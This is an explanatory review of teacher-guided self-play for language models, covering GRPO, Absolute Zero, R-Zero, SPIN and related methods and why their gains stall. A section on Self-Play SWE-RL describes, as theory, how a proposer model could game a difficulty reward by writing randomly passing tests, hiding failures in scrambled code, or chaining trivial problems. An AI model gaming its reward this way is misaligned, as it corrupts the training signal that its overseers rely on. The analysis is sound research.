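# Teacher-guided self-play for language models: can a stronger teacher start and sustain a student's self-improvement?

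## What self-play with a teacher means

In self-play, a language model trains on problems that it or a copy of it has written. The model attempts the problems, a checker grades the attempts, and the grades determine how the model's weights change. The cycle then repeats with new problems. Self-play is attractive because human-written problems with known answers are scarce, while a model can write as many as its trainers' computing budget allows. In teacher-guided self-play, researchers add another model, called the teacher, to help with some part of the cycle. The teacher is usually stronger than the model being trained, called the student, and is usually frozen, meaning its weights never change.

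*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in principle limits what a model can learn through self-play. In practice, existing methods tend to plateau, so researchers add a teacher. It is hard to tell whether the teacher prevents the plateau, because a student with a stronger model to copy will probably improve at something even if the self-play contributes nothing.

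### Examples and attempts

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on questions paired with good answers, raising the probability it assigns to each token of an answer, given the tokens before it.

Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own answers. A checker gives each answer a reward, commonly 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the update makes the tokens of better-rewarded answers more probable and those of worse-rewarded answers less probable.

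*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which the change in weights that would make a piece of text more probable is multiplied by a coefficient. In fine-tuning, the text comes from outside the model and the coefficient is always 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the text and the coefficient depends on the reward. Much of the case for a teacher is that fine-tuning can therefore show a student a solution it would never have written, while reinforcement learning can only reweight what the student already writes at least occasionally.

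### Why a unanimous group gives no update

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard form of reinforcement learning for mathematics and code. For each problem the student makes a group of G complete attempts, or rollouts. Each rollout i gets a reward rᵢ, and from it an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

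Training makes every token in a rollout more probable if the rollout's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The group mean replaces the second network that older methods trained to estimate how well the model would do.

If one of four rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model still applies, but it carries no information about the problem.

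Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the connection is exact for right-or-wrong rewards. Leaving aside that penalty and the usual limits on step size, the update points from the failures towards the successes. If k of the G rollouts succeed, it is scaled by √(k(G − k))/G, which is the standard deviation of the rewards. This factor is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail, in which case they call the group silent.

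Let p be the solve rate, the probability that one rollout on this problem succeeds. If rollouts are independent, all G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Solve rate p | Mixed groups, G = 4 | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Average rollouts until one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
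| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | 3 |

The last column is calculated with a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. The table is symmetric, so a problem that the student solves 90% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 10% of the time. Here p is the solve rate on a single problem, not the average over a pool. If the student always solves half the problems in a pool and never solves the other half, the average solve rate is 0.5, but no group is ever mixed.

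Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails are common in real problem pools. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems on which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had made 64 attempts each. With groups of four, 59% would be silent; with groups of eight, 44%; and with groups of 64, 17%. The share can be higher in self-play. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model plant bugs in code repositories and a student try to repair them, with four attempts per bug. Of 63 groups, the student failed every attempt in 47, succeeded in every attempt in 3, and had mixed results in 13. So 79% of the groups used computation without updating the student, though the diagnostic was small and most of the useful groups came from a few source tasks.

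The common remedy is to discard silent groups. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until every group in the training batch is mixed, a step called dynamic sampling. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this step for mathematics above DAPO's other changes, but notes that discarded problems still use up rollouts. Dynamic sampling also doesn't help the student learn the problems it discards. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) tracked 147 problems that a small student had failed in all 64 attempts, and found that the vast majority remained unlearnable throughout GRPO training.

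### The loop, and where a teacher can enter it

One pass through a self-play loop is a round, and it has five steps.

1. Propose. A model in the role of proposer writes new problems. It may be the student itself or a separately trained copy.
2. Filter. A rule, the gate, decides which problems enter the training pool. It may reject malformed problems, or ones that look too easy or too hard.
3. Solve. The student, now as solver, makes several rollouts on each problem.
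4. Grade. A verifier (a program such as a test suite or a proof checker) or a judge (a language model that scores answers) assigns rewards.
5. Update. The trainer changes the solver's weights using those rewards, and often the proposer's weights too, with a reward for problems of useful difficulty.

Two 2025 systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, run such a loop without an outside model. A teacher can contribute to four parts of the loop: the problems, the filter, the grades and the solutions.

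A teacher that writes or filters problems shapes what the student practises on but doesn't show it how to solve them. A teacher that grades supplies a standard of correctness where no program can, but its grading errors become part of what the student learns. A teacher that supplies solutions gives the most direct help, and it directly addresses the silent groups. The student of Liang and colleagues failed every attempt on 47 bugs, and their frozen teacher, given four tries at each, repaired 17 of them. Those repairs can serve as fine-tuning examples. The teacher can also give only part of an answer. The method in *Unlocking the Unsolvable* reveals a fraction of the teacher's reasoning as a hint and has the student write a complete solution.

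Teacher-guided self-play overlaps with distillation when the teacher helps with solutions. Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student wrote. If the student improves after studying the teacher's corrections, some of the gain comes from copying, and how much is an empirical question.

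### From board games to language

Self-play is much older than language models. Programs learned checkers in the 1950s, backgammon in the 1990s and Go in the 2010s by playing against themselves. Board games suit the method unusually well. The rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, so every game can be graded correctly and automatically. A copy of the player also makes an opponent of about the right strength at every stage of learning.

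Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, moved the idea away from contests. They split one agent into two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in an environment, for instance walking through a maze and flipping a light switch, and then stops. Bob must either undo what she did or, after a reset, repeat it. With t_A and t_B for the time each takes, and γ for a scaling constant, the rewards are

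R_B = −γ t_B and R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A).

Bob earns more reward the faster he finishes a task. Alice earns more when Bob takes longer than she did, but her own time reduces her reward, so she does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. In a toy corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never had to travel far. A trained Alice kept lengthening the tasks as he improved.

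Most current self-play for language models descends from this scheme, with the proposer as Alice and the solver as Bob, but it loses some of the scheme's constraints on tasks. Alice sets a task by carrying it out, so she cannot set an impossible one if the environment resets. When Bob must instead undo what Alice did, the environment has to be reversible or nearly so. Sukhbaatar and colleagues restricted the method to these two cases. A language model, however, can write a problem that contradicts itself or has several defensible answers, and it can write one without being able to solve it. Alice's tasks also stayed short because harder ones took her more effort, but a language model does not necessarily need more effort to write a harder problem.

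Grading is also uneven across domains. Code has tests and formal mathematics has proof checkers, which come close to the rules of a game, but creative writing and scientific hypotheses have nothing similar. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) add that without an observable success rate, the proposer cannot tell how hard its problems are either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) identify the reliability of the evaluator as the bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement they examined. That seems right, but even a perfect evaluator of answers would not be enough. Bailey and colleagues worked in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every proof, and without a further safeguard their proposer still degenerated into writing needlessly convoluted theorems. The proof checker determines whether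 a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth practising on, a problem that does not arise in Go.

### Three things called a teacher

The word "teacher" has three meanings in this literature, and a reader who moves between papers can easily mistake one for another.

For Liang and colleagues, the teacher is a separate, stronger model whose weights stay frozen while the student trains. In other work, the teacher is whatever chooses or sets the student's tasks. In *Learning to Teach* (2018), the teacher selects training data and is itself trained, with a reward based on the student's progress. In *Multi-level meta-reinforcement learning with skill-based curriculum* (2026), which is not about language models, it supplies a graded series of problems with hints. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), teacher and student are the same network with the same weights,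 but only the teacher's prompt contains a reference solution. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns its own probabilities to each next token in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes variants in which the teacher is a frozen snapshot of the student or a running average of the student's past weights.

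Here, "teacher" means the outside model, "proposer" means the role that writes problems, and "self-teacher" means the student's own model with some advantage, such as extra information like a reference solution. The distinction affects how a result can be interpreted. Overtaking a stronger teacher is surprising, but overtaking a proposer may not be, since the proposer was never supposed to be better at solving problems. With a self-teacher, there is no stronger model to overtake, though the reference solution still needs a source.

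### The question in testable form

Teacher-guided self-play succeeds if the student keeps improving from round to round and ends up better than either plain self-play or plain distillation would have made it with the same total compute. That total has to include the teacher's compute, which can be the larger share. Both comparisons are necessary, because an improvement over self-play alone might only show that a stronger model's answers are useful, which is already widely accepted, and an improvement over distillation alone might come entirely from the self-play.

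Liang and colleagues come close to running this test. Their student began at 27.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software repositories. Plain self-play raised its score to 29.1%, and distillation from the teacher raised it to 30.8%. Adding only the teacher's repairs to self-play gave 29.9%, less than distillation alone. Their full method, in which the teacher's results also decide which tasks the student trains on, reached 31.7%. Its lead over distillation is 0.9 points, about one standard deviation across the three evaluation seeds. The training budgets also differed, since the distilled student learned from more than 6,500 task instances while the self-play loop grew from 101 seed issues. Liang and colleagues report approximately matched budgets only for the two teacher-guided versions of self-play. The difference is clearer on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line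 tasks that none of the students trained on. Distillation lowered the score from 11.0% to 9.8%, while the full method raised it to 17.2%.

The same experiment provides less evidence about whether improvement continues. The student scored 28.5%, 30.2% and 31.7% after rounds 0, 1 and 2, where round 0 was a warm-up on solutions from another model. The teacher scored 38.5%, so the student was still well below it, and copying could account for further gains. Two rounds of growth are too few to tell whether the loop sustains itself or just hasn't reached its plateau yet. Bailey and colleagues, who set out to study plateaus, ran their loop for 200 rounds.

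## The loop without a teacher, and why it stalls

Absolute Zero and R-Zero have become common baselines for what a student can do without a teacher. Both start from a base model with no human-written training problems, and both report sizeable gains. They differ mainly in how they get the right answers. Absolute Zero runs code, while R-Zero takes a vote among the model's own answers.

### Absolute Zero: running the code

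*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to both propose and solve tasks. Every task involves a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. In deduction tasks, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output. In induction tasks, it sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on unseen pairs.

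For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only a program and an input, so it doesn't have to supply the answer. Its prompt contains a few earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. The interpreter also grades the solver's answers. In abduction, it runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the required output. The reward is therefore grounded, meaning that it is computed against an answer known to be right.

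The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's rollouts that succeed:

reward = 1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 otherwise.

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver still gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight rollouts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for a problem solved four times. A single update then trains both roles. It compares each reward only with others from the same role and task type, so an easy batch of deductions doesn't make the induction rewards count as below average.

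Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task, the identity function, a program that returns its input. Starting from that task, the 7-billion-parameter coding version of the open model Qwen2.5 improved its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in their comparison, which had trained on human-curated problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

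The 7-billion-parameter model practised only on short programs, yet most of its gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, compared with 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. It probably knew much of that mathematics already. The result for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different family, fits this reading, as it gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from reinforcement learning on human-curated problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, also warn that self-play can raise scores by drawing on memorised pretraining knowledge. Making such knowledge easier to use is worthwhile, but a model has a limited amount of it.

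### R-Zero: voting on the answer

A code interpreter can't check the answers to most problems. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions in ordinary language and relies on a majority vote instead. Two copies of the same base model become separate networks, a proposer (called the challenger in the paper) and a solver.

Each round begins by training the proposer while the solver stays frozen. The solver answers every new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If q is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the proposer's reward is

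1 − 2|q − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the batch. The first part is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. The proposer is then frozen and writes 8,000 questions, which the solver again answers ten times each. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven answers match the label. Finally, the solver trains on these questions with GRPO, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

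Three rounds of R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to between 49.1 and 49.9 (the paper gives both figures). A solver that practised on questions from an untrained proposer reached 45.0. The first round with a trained proposer beat that control by 3.7 points, so most of the benefit from training the proposer came in that round. The 8-billion model rose from 48.6 to 53.7 in the main table, and practice with the untrained proposer accounts for 3.5 of those 5.1 points. A good part of R-Zero's gain therefore comes from practising on self-written questions, even without adapting their difficulty.

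q measures how often the sampled answers agree, not how often they are correct. Half the answers may agree because a question is hard, because it is ambiguous, or because half the rollouts make the same mistake, and the proposer gets the full reward in every case. Huang and colleagues argue that the filter helps because questions with very little agreement are often ill-posed. That is reasonable, but the filter also discards questions with strong agreement, whose labels are usually the most trustworthy, and keeps only those on which the vote was fairly close.

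According to VentureBeat, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, and the share fell as the questions became harder. Even in the first round, then, training rewarded a wrong answer on about one question in five. The problem grows as the proposer improves, because the solver has to label the harder questions as well as answer them.

In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues observe that demonstrated gains track the strength of the checking signal, which is strongest with formal verifiers and weakest when a model assesses itself. R-Zero and Absolute Zero fit this pattern less neatly. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero in mathematics by 3.5 points on the 4-billion model and by 1.0 on the 8-billion model, despite its less reliable labels, probably because it practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero practised on code. Over three rounds at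 least, a model can gain more from practising the tested subject with noisy grading than from practising a related subject with perfect grading.

### When the majority is wrong

A self-consistency reward scores an answer by its agreement with the model's other answers to the same problem, without checking whether it is correct. In the fractional form, an answer's reward is the share of all answers, itself included, that agree with it. R-Zero uses an all-or-nothing form, in which only the most common answer receives a reward.

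Suppose the solver gives 16 answers to a problem. Eight share the same wrong answer, six are right, and the other two are wrong and match no other answer. The fractional rewards are 8/16 = 0.5, 6/16 = 0.375 and 1/16 = 0.0625. Their mean over the 16 answers is about 0.40 and their standard deviation about 0.14. The table gives the resulting GRPO advantages, alongside those from the all-or-nothing vote and a grounded reward.

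| Answer | Rollouts | Fractional agreement | All-or-nothing vote | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answer | 8 | +0.73 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| Right answer | 6 | −0.17 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| Isolated wrong answers | 2 | −2.41 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

Both forms of self-consistency make the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. The all-or-nothing vote penalizes the right answer more, giving it the same score as the two isolated errors.

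More generally, if the distinct answers have shares s₁, s₂, …, the mean fractional reward is the sum of their squares. An answer gains probability only if its share exceeds that sum. The most common answer's share is never below it, so in expectation its lead grows with every update. A self-consistency reward therefore improves the student on problems where its most common answer is right and harms it on the others. *CoVerRL* calls the result a consensus trap, in which the model's answers become less varied and it grows more confident in its systematic errors.

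The reward can still work well where the majority is usually right. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used the all-or-nothing vote with a 3-billion-parameter model that was given only a topic. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. But a control that used a format reward reached 82.6% and 55.3%, so about 70% of the apparent gain in algebra could come from learning to format answers correctly.

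Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues decide against having the proposer supply answers to its own arithmetic and algebra questions. The proposer and solver begin as the same model, so there is no reason to trust one over the other. For programming, the proposer writes unit tests, since a test is often easier to write than a solution.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools, using a program to check part of each problem and relying on agreement between the proposer and solver for the rest. The proposer writes a user's request, a menu of tools and the call it considers correct. A program checks that the chosen tool is on the menu, that the required parameters are present and that their values appear in the request. These checks don't prove that the call is what the user needed, so the solver also scores how well the call fits the request, and the system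 keeps only tasks on which the solver's attempts agree with the proposer's call. The proposer's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts match its call, and it gets no difficulty reward when none do.

Tool-R0 improved on its base model by a relative 92.5% and outperformed models trained on existing tool-calling datasets. Still, when two copies of one model agree, they may be making the same mistake. Acikgoz and colleagues also found that the two roles needed separate weights or they interfered with each other, whereas Absolute Zero trains both roles in one network.

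### How long the gains last

When Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for more rounds, models of every size eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, and the largest in that test, with 4 billion, improved for three rounds before declining. After 200 training steps in Absolute Zero, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on tasks like those they had practised, while the 3-billion model seemed to have levelled off. Larger models appear to stall later, but neither experiment shows that size prevents a stall.

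Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, followed six self-improvement methods for 15 rounds each, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy rose, levelled off and fell in all six. They examined one of these runs, a bare version of the loop, most closely:

| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
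|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The fall in the third column is more worrying because the student lost the ability to solve some problems, at least within eight tries. If it had only become less reliable, eight attempts would still have found most of the old solutions. This loop graded answers against the true ones, so false majorities can't explain the decline. The pattern recurred with a Llama model and on programming problems.

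*MM-Zero* (2026), which trains a model that handles images as well as text, appears to be an exception. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and its average accuracy was still rising at round 5, when it reached 56.6%. This is encouraging, but accuracy could still fall later, as it did in Wang and colleagues' bare loop, which was near its best at round 4.

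A small amount of outside material seems to help. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the proposer receives a few human-labelled examples each round, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and synthetic examples. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 3.0 points higher this way than with R-Zero. A strict test of a teacher would therefore compare it with a loop that uses a handful of human examples, which may be much cheaper than a stronger model.

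### What the student can't tell apart

The most common explanation of both the gains and the stall is the generation-verification gap. In the self-questioning paper, Chen and colleagues take the idea from Song and colleagues (2024) and describe it as the difference in difficulty between producing a correct solution and checking one. A student that checks solutions better than it produces them can improve by training on the answers that pass its own check.

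A small calculation shows how this works. Let p again be the student's solve rate on a problem. Its check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If it trains until it reproduces the accepted answers in proportion, its new probability of being right is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This exceeds p only when a is greater than b (leaving aside problems the student always or never solves). With p = 0.4, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the student improves from 40% to 57%. If its check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the student gains nothing.

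Under the formula, repeated rounds with fixed a and b would take the student to 100%. But b doesn't stay fixed, because each round removes the errors that the student can recognise and leaves the ones it can't. Suppose that 40% of its answers are right, 40% are wrong in ways it can detect, and 20% are wrong but it can't tell them from right ones. Removing all the detectable errors raises its accuracy to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, and no further. In general the ceiling is p/(p + u), where u is the initial share of undetectable errors.

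This assumes that training only changes the proportions of answers the student already gives, and that the student's checking doesn't improve. Neither is strictly true, because practice on one problem can help with another, and a better solver may become a better checker. Liu and colleagues want loops to use this by carrying the solver's improvements back into the proposer and the verifier, but they add that current reward designs don't guarantee that the verifier improves.

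In a related account, which Wang and colleagues credit to Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025), self-improvement is described as sharpening, where training moves a model towards the outputs to which it already assigns the highest probability. Voting is the clearest case. With enough rounds, and no learning carried over between problems, the student ends up always giving the answer that was initially its most common. Its final accuracy is then the share of problems on which that answer was right.

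Suppose a student is right half the time on average across 100 problems, and its most common answer is right on 60 of them. Sharpening raises its accuracy from 50% to 60%, but on the other 40 problems, the right answers it used to give occasionally disappear. So the student's accuracy on a single attempt can improve while the number of problems it can ever solve shrinks. Wang and colleagues' run went worse than this simple model predicts, because both measures fell from round 4 onwards.

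### Learnable information

Two 2026 papers try to measure the "learnable information" that the loop runs out of, but they mean different things by the term.

Wang and colleagues measure how much each round's data differ from the previous round's. They fit a small language model to the questions and answers from round t − 1, and then measure how badly it predicts the text of round t. Let ℓ(D) be the average negative log-probability per token that the small model assigns to a dataset D, which is high when the text surprises it. The learnable information gain is

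C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1}).

If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, C_t equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that round to the new one (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) plus the change in entropy, or variety. In the bare loop, C_t reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that level raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage point of the best checkpoint.

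C_t looks useful as a warning signal, and it needs no held-out answers. It is weaker as an explanation because it measures novelty but not correctness, so a proposer that wrote nonsense would produce a large C_t. It can also be near zero while the data are still changing, if a loss of variety cancels out the divergence.

Wang and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Let X be the ability that the student is meant to acquire and P_t its weights at round t. Assume that the student's problems, answers and updates use no information about X apart from what is already in P_t, and that any randomness involved is independent of X. Then

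I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The proof is short: everything in the new weights comes from the old weights and irrelevant noise, and processing can't create information about a third thing. Outside data, or checks against true answers, break the assumption. That means the theorem can't explain why their bare loop declined, since it had true answers to check against. The narrowing of its solutions is a better explanation there.

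R-Zero's gains are consistent with the theorem, because the theorem limits the information in the weights, and a student may hold information that it can't yet use. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic has, in this sense, all the information needed to factor a large number, but may still be unable to do it.

Liu and colleagues build their definition around this difference. They consider all the models that fit within a given number of parameters and a given amount of computation, and choose the model P that minimises

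(length of P) + (expected length of the data X when encoded using P).

The length of the chosen model measures the learnable information, and the second term measures what still looks random. A string of identical characters has little of either, while a table of random digits has a large second term but nothing to learn. The same data can look structured to a large model and random to a small one. A loop can therefore make progress without new information by using an easy computation to create practice at a hard one. Absolute Zero does this by running a program forwards and having the solver work backwards from the output.

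Liu and colleagues argue that learnable information should rise from round to round for a model to improve steadily. When they reran self-play on Absolute Zero's three types of task, it fluctuated sharply instead. They also found that stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information, which supports using a teacher. But the amount a solver could extract rose with the solver's size and then fell, so a stronger proposer doesn't guarantee that the solver will learn more. Liu and colleagues call these experiments diagnostic, and acknowledge that their measure is new and that not everything learnable is useful.

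### SPIN, and what a teacher can add

The simplest way to bring in outside information is to give the student a fixed set of good answers. SPIN, a 2024 method that Wang and colleagues include among their six, does this in the form of self-play. In each round the student answers a set of questions, and training teaches its next version to prefer the fixed answer y⁺ to the student's own answer y⁻. The loss for a pair is

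−log σ(d), where d = β[log(p(y⁺)/p_old(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p_old(y⁻))].

Here p is the probability under the model in training, and p_old is the probability under the previous version. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of the fixed answer relative to the student's own answer.

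The loop stops improving the student once the student's answers follow the same distribution as the fixed ones. Swapping y⁺ and y⁻ then leaves a pair's probability unchanged, so every pair with difference d has an equally likely counterpart with difference −d. Their combined loss, −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), is smallest when d = 0, which is already true of the unchanged student, so no update can lower the expected loss. In expectation, the first step of each round also points in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the fixed answers, so SPIN stops where fine-tuning would.

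The argument holds no matter who wrote the fixed answers. If a stronger model wrote them, SPIN is a teacher-guided loop in which the student can at best match the teacher, including its mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SPIN raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's mathematics score from 42.6 to 45.3, while R-Zero, which had no fixed answers to imitate, raised it to 48.9.

With a teacher that grades, the student has a different ceiling. In the earlier example, undetectable errors held the student at 67%. If the teacher catches half of those errors and rejects no right answers, the ceiling becomes 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The teacher only has to recognise mistakes that the student misses, not solve the problem, so the student could in principle end up more accurate than the teacher. A teacher that misses the same errors as the student would add nothing, however much stronger it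 was elsewhere.

Grading can't help when p is zero, because the ceiling p/(p + u) is also zero. The student then needs a solution, a hint, or easier problems that lead up to the hard one. The easier problems don't tie the student to the teacher's answers either.

Liu and colleagues would call most of this distillation. They reserve "self-evolution" for loops in which the model's own weaker proposing and checking train a stronger solver, and say that a loop doesn't qualify if a stronger model proposes and verifies. This distinction fairly describes where the information comes from, but it is less useful for predicting how far the student can go, because the teacher's performance is a ceiling only when the student copies the teacher's answers.

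## Generating problems at the right difficulty

The first choice in designing a self-play loop is which model writes the problems and how to reward it. Absolute Zero and R-Zero both reward the proposer for difficulty, which puts its reward in conflict with the solver's. The solver gets more reward for succeeding, while the proposer gets more when the solver keeps failing at a certain rate. Neither reward depends on whether the solver learns anything useful.

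### A reward for difficulty

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyze the consequences of this conflict in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. In their system, one 32-billion-parameter coding model both plants bugs in real software repositories and repairs them. For each bug, the model acts as proposer and submits a patch that breaks the code, a script that runs the tests, a program that reads the results, and a second patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would expose the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the tests pass on the original code, that some fail on the broken code, and that every changed file contributes to the failure. The model then acts as solver, with the original versions of the deleted or weakened tests as its specification, and must make them pass.

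If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −α if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise, with α = 0.8.

For valid bugs this is Absolute Zero's reward, stretched and shifted, so the same analysis applies to both.

The proposer's reward comes from a handful of attempts, not from the true solve rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the solver makes G attempts, the expected reward for a valid bug works out to

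R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)^G].

The term (1 − p)^G is the probability that every attempt fails, in which case a nearly full reward becomes a penalty. With eight attempts, the expected reward is 0.05 at p = 0.1, 0.37 at p = 0.26 and 0.09 at p = 0.5. The expected reward is highest when (1 − p)^(G−1) = 1/G, which gives a p of about 0.26 for eight attempts and about 0.06 for 64. Wei and colleagues put the peak for eight attempts at around 0.2.

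The best target solve rate therefore depends only on the number of attempts, not on the subject or the solver. A proposer that can keep the solve rate at this target gains nothing by writing better problems.

### The proposer's best strategy

The most direct way to hold the solve rate at the target is to make success independent of the solver's answer. If the proposer can write the tests, it can write one that passes at random 26% of the time. Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy because the proposer gets its maximum expected reward whatever the solver does.

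Some obvious rules don't prevent it:

1. The trainers could require a test to give the same result every time. The proposer can then compute the "random" number from the text of the solver's code. The same code always gets the same result, but different repairs still pass or fail by chance.
2. They could require the original code to pass. The proposer can add an exception that recognises the original code.
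3. They could stop the proposer from changing the tests. It can then hide the random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

In the last case, the strategy isn't strictly dominant because the solver could still make things worse, but the solver's best response is to do nothing. Wei and colleagues' system restores the original test files before grading, which rules out the simplest version of the strategy. But the proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, so it keeps some of the freedom it would need to use the strategy.

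In this state, the updates would be noise, because the successes would be no better than the failures. The loop would still appear to be working. At a solve rate of 0.26, about 91% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, so nearly every group produces an update.

A proposer with less freedom can still fall into what Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, where it finds one kind of problem with an adjustable difficulty and keeps adjusting it. It might set longer and longer multiplications, or chain several medium problems together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each problem right 80% of the time, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time. When its accuracy on each problem improves to 90%, a chain of 13 brings the solve rate back to 25%. These problems are valid and correctly graded, so checking them with a code interpreter, as Absolute Zero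 does, doesn't prevent this.

A proposer that fully exploits the rules teaches the solver almost nothing, whereas in Go, exploiting every consequence of the rules makes a player strong. Wei and colleagues conclude that trainers shouldn't let the proposer optimise too far. They recommend basing its problems on large and varied real data, and keeping it close to the behaviour that its instructions produced at the start.

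They present these strategies as theory, and suggest that a proposer unaware of its own training setup might never find them. In their actual run, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro over 150 training steps. It stayed ahead of a model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written issues in the same repositories. The problem they observed was milder. When simply prompted for bugs, the proposer made trivial one-line changes. Prompting it to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo old changes from the repository's history, worked better.

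In the same experiments, rewarding difficulty brought little benefit over 150 steps. When Wei and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with one that depended only on passing the validity checks, the results were almost the same. They suspect that one number from eight noisy attempts gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard. Fresh bugs did matter, since a solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs did worse. In this system, rewarding difficulty would probably do more harm the longer and harder the proposer trained.

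### A stronger model writes the problems

One remedy is to generate the problems with a model that the loop never trains. This frozen teacher receives no reward, so it cannot learn to exploit one. *Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher and base models of 8 to 14 billion parameters as students.

The loop starts from 100 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. The student attempts each problem eight times and the teacher grades the attempts. For each failure, the teacher reads the wrong solution and writes a new problem aimed at the same mistake, with a worked solution. The new problems join the pool for the next round. The student trains on pairs of one right and one wrong solution, using the same form of loss as SPIN. If all eight attempts failed, the reference solution serves as the right one, so even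 a problem the student can't solve produces an update.

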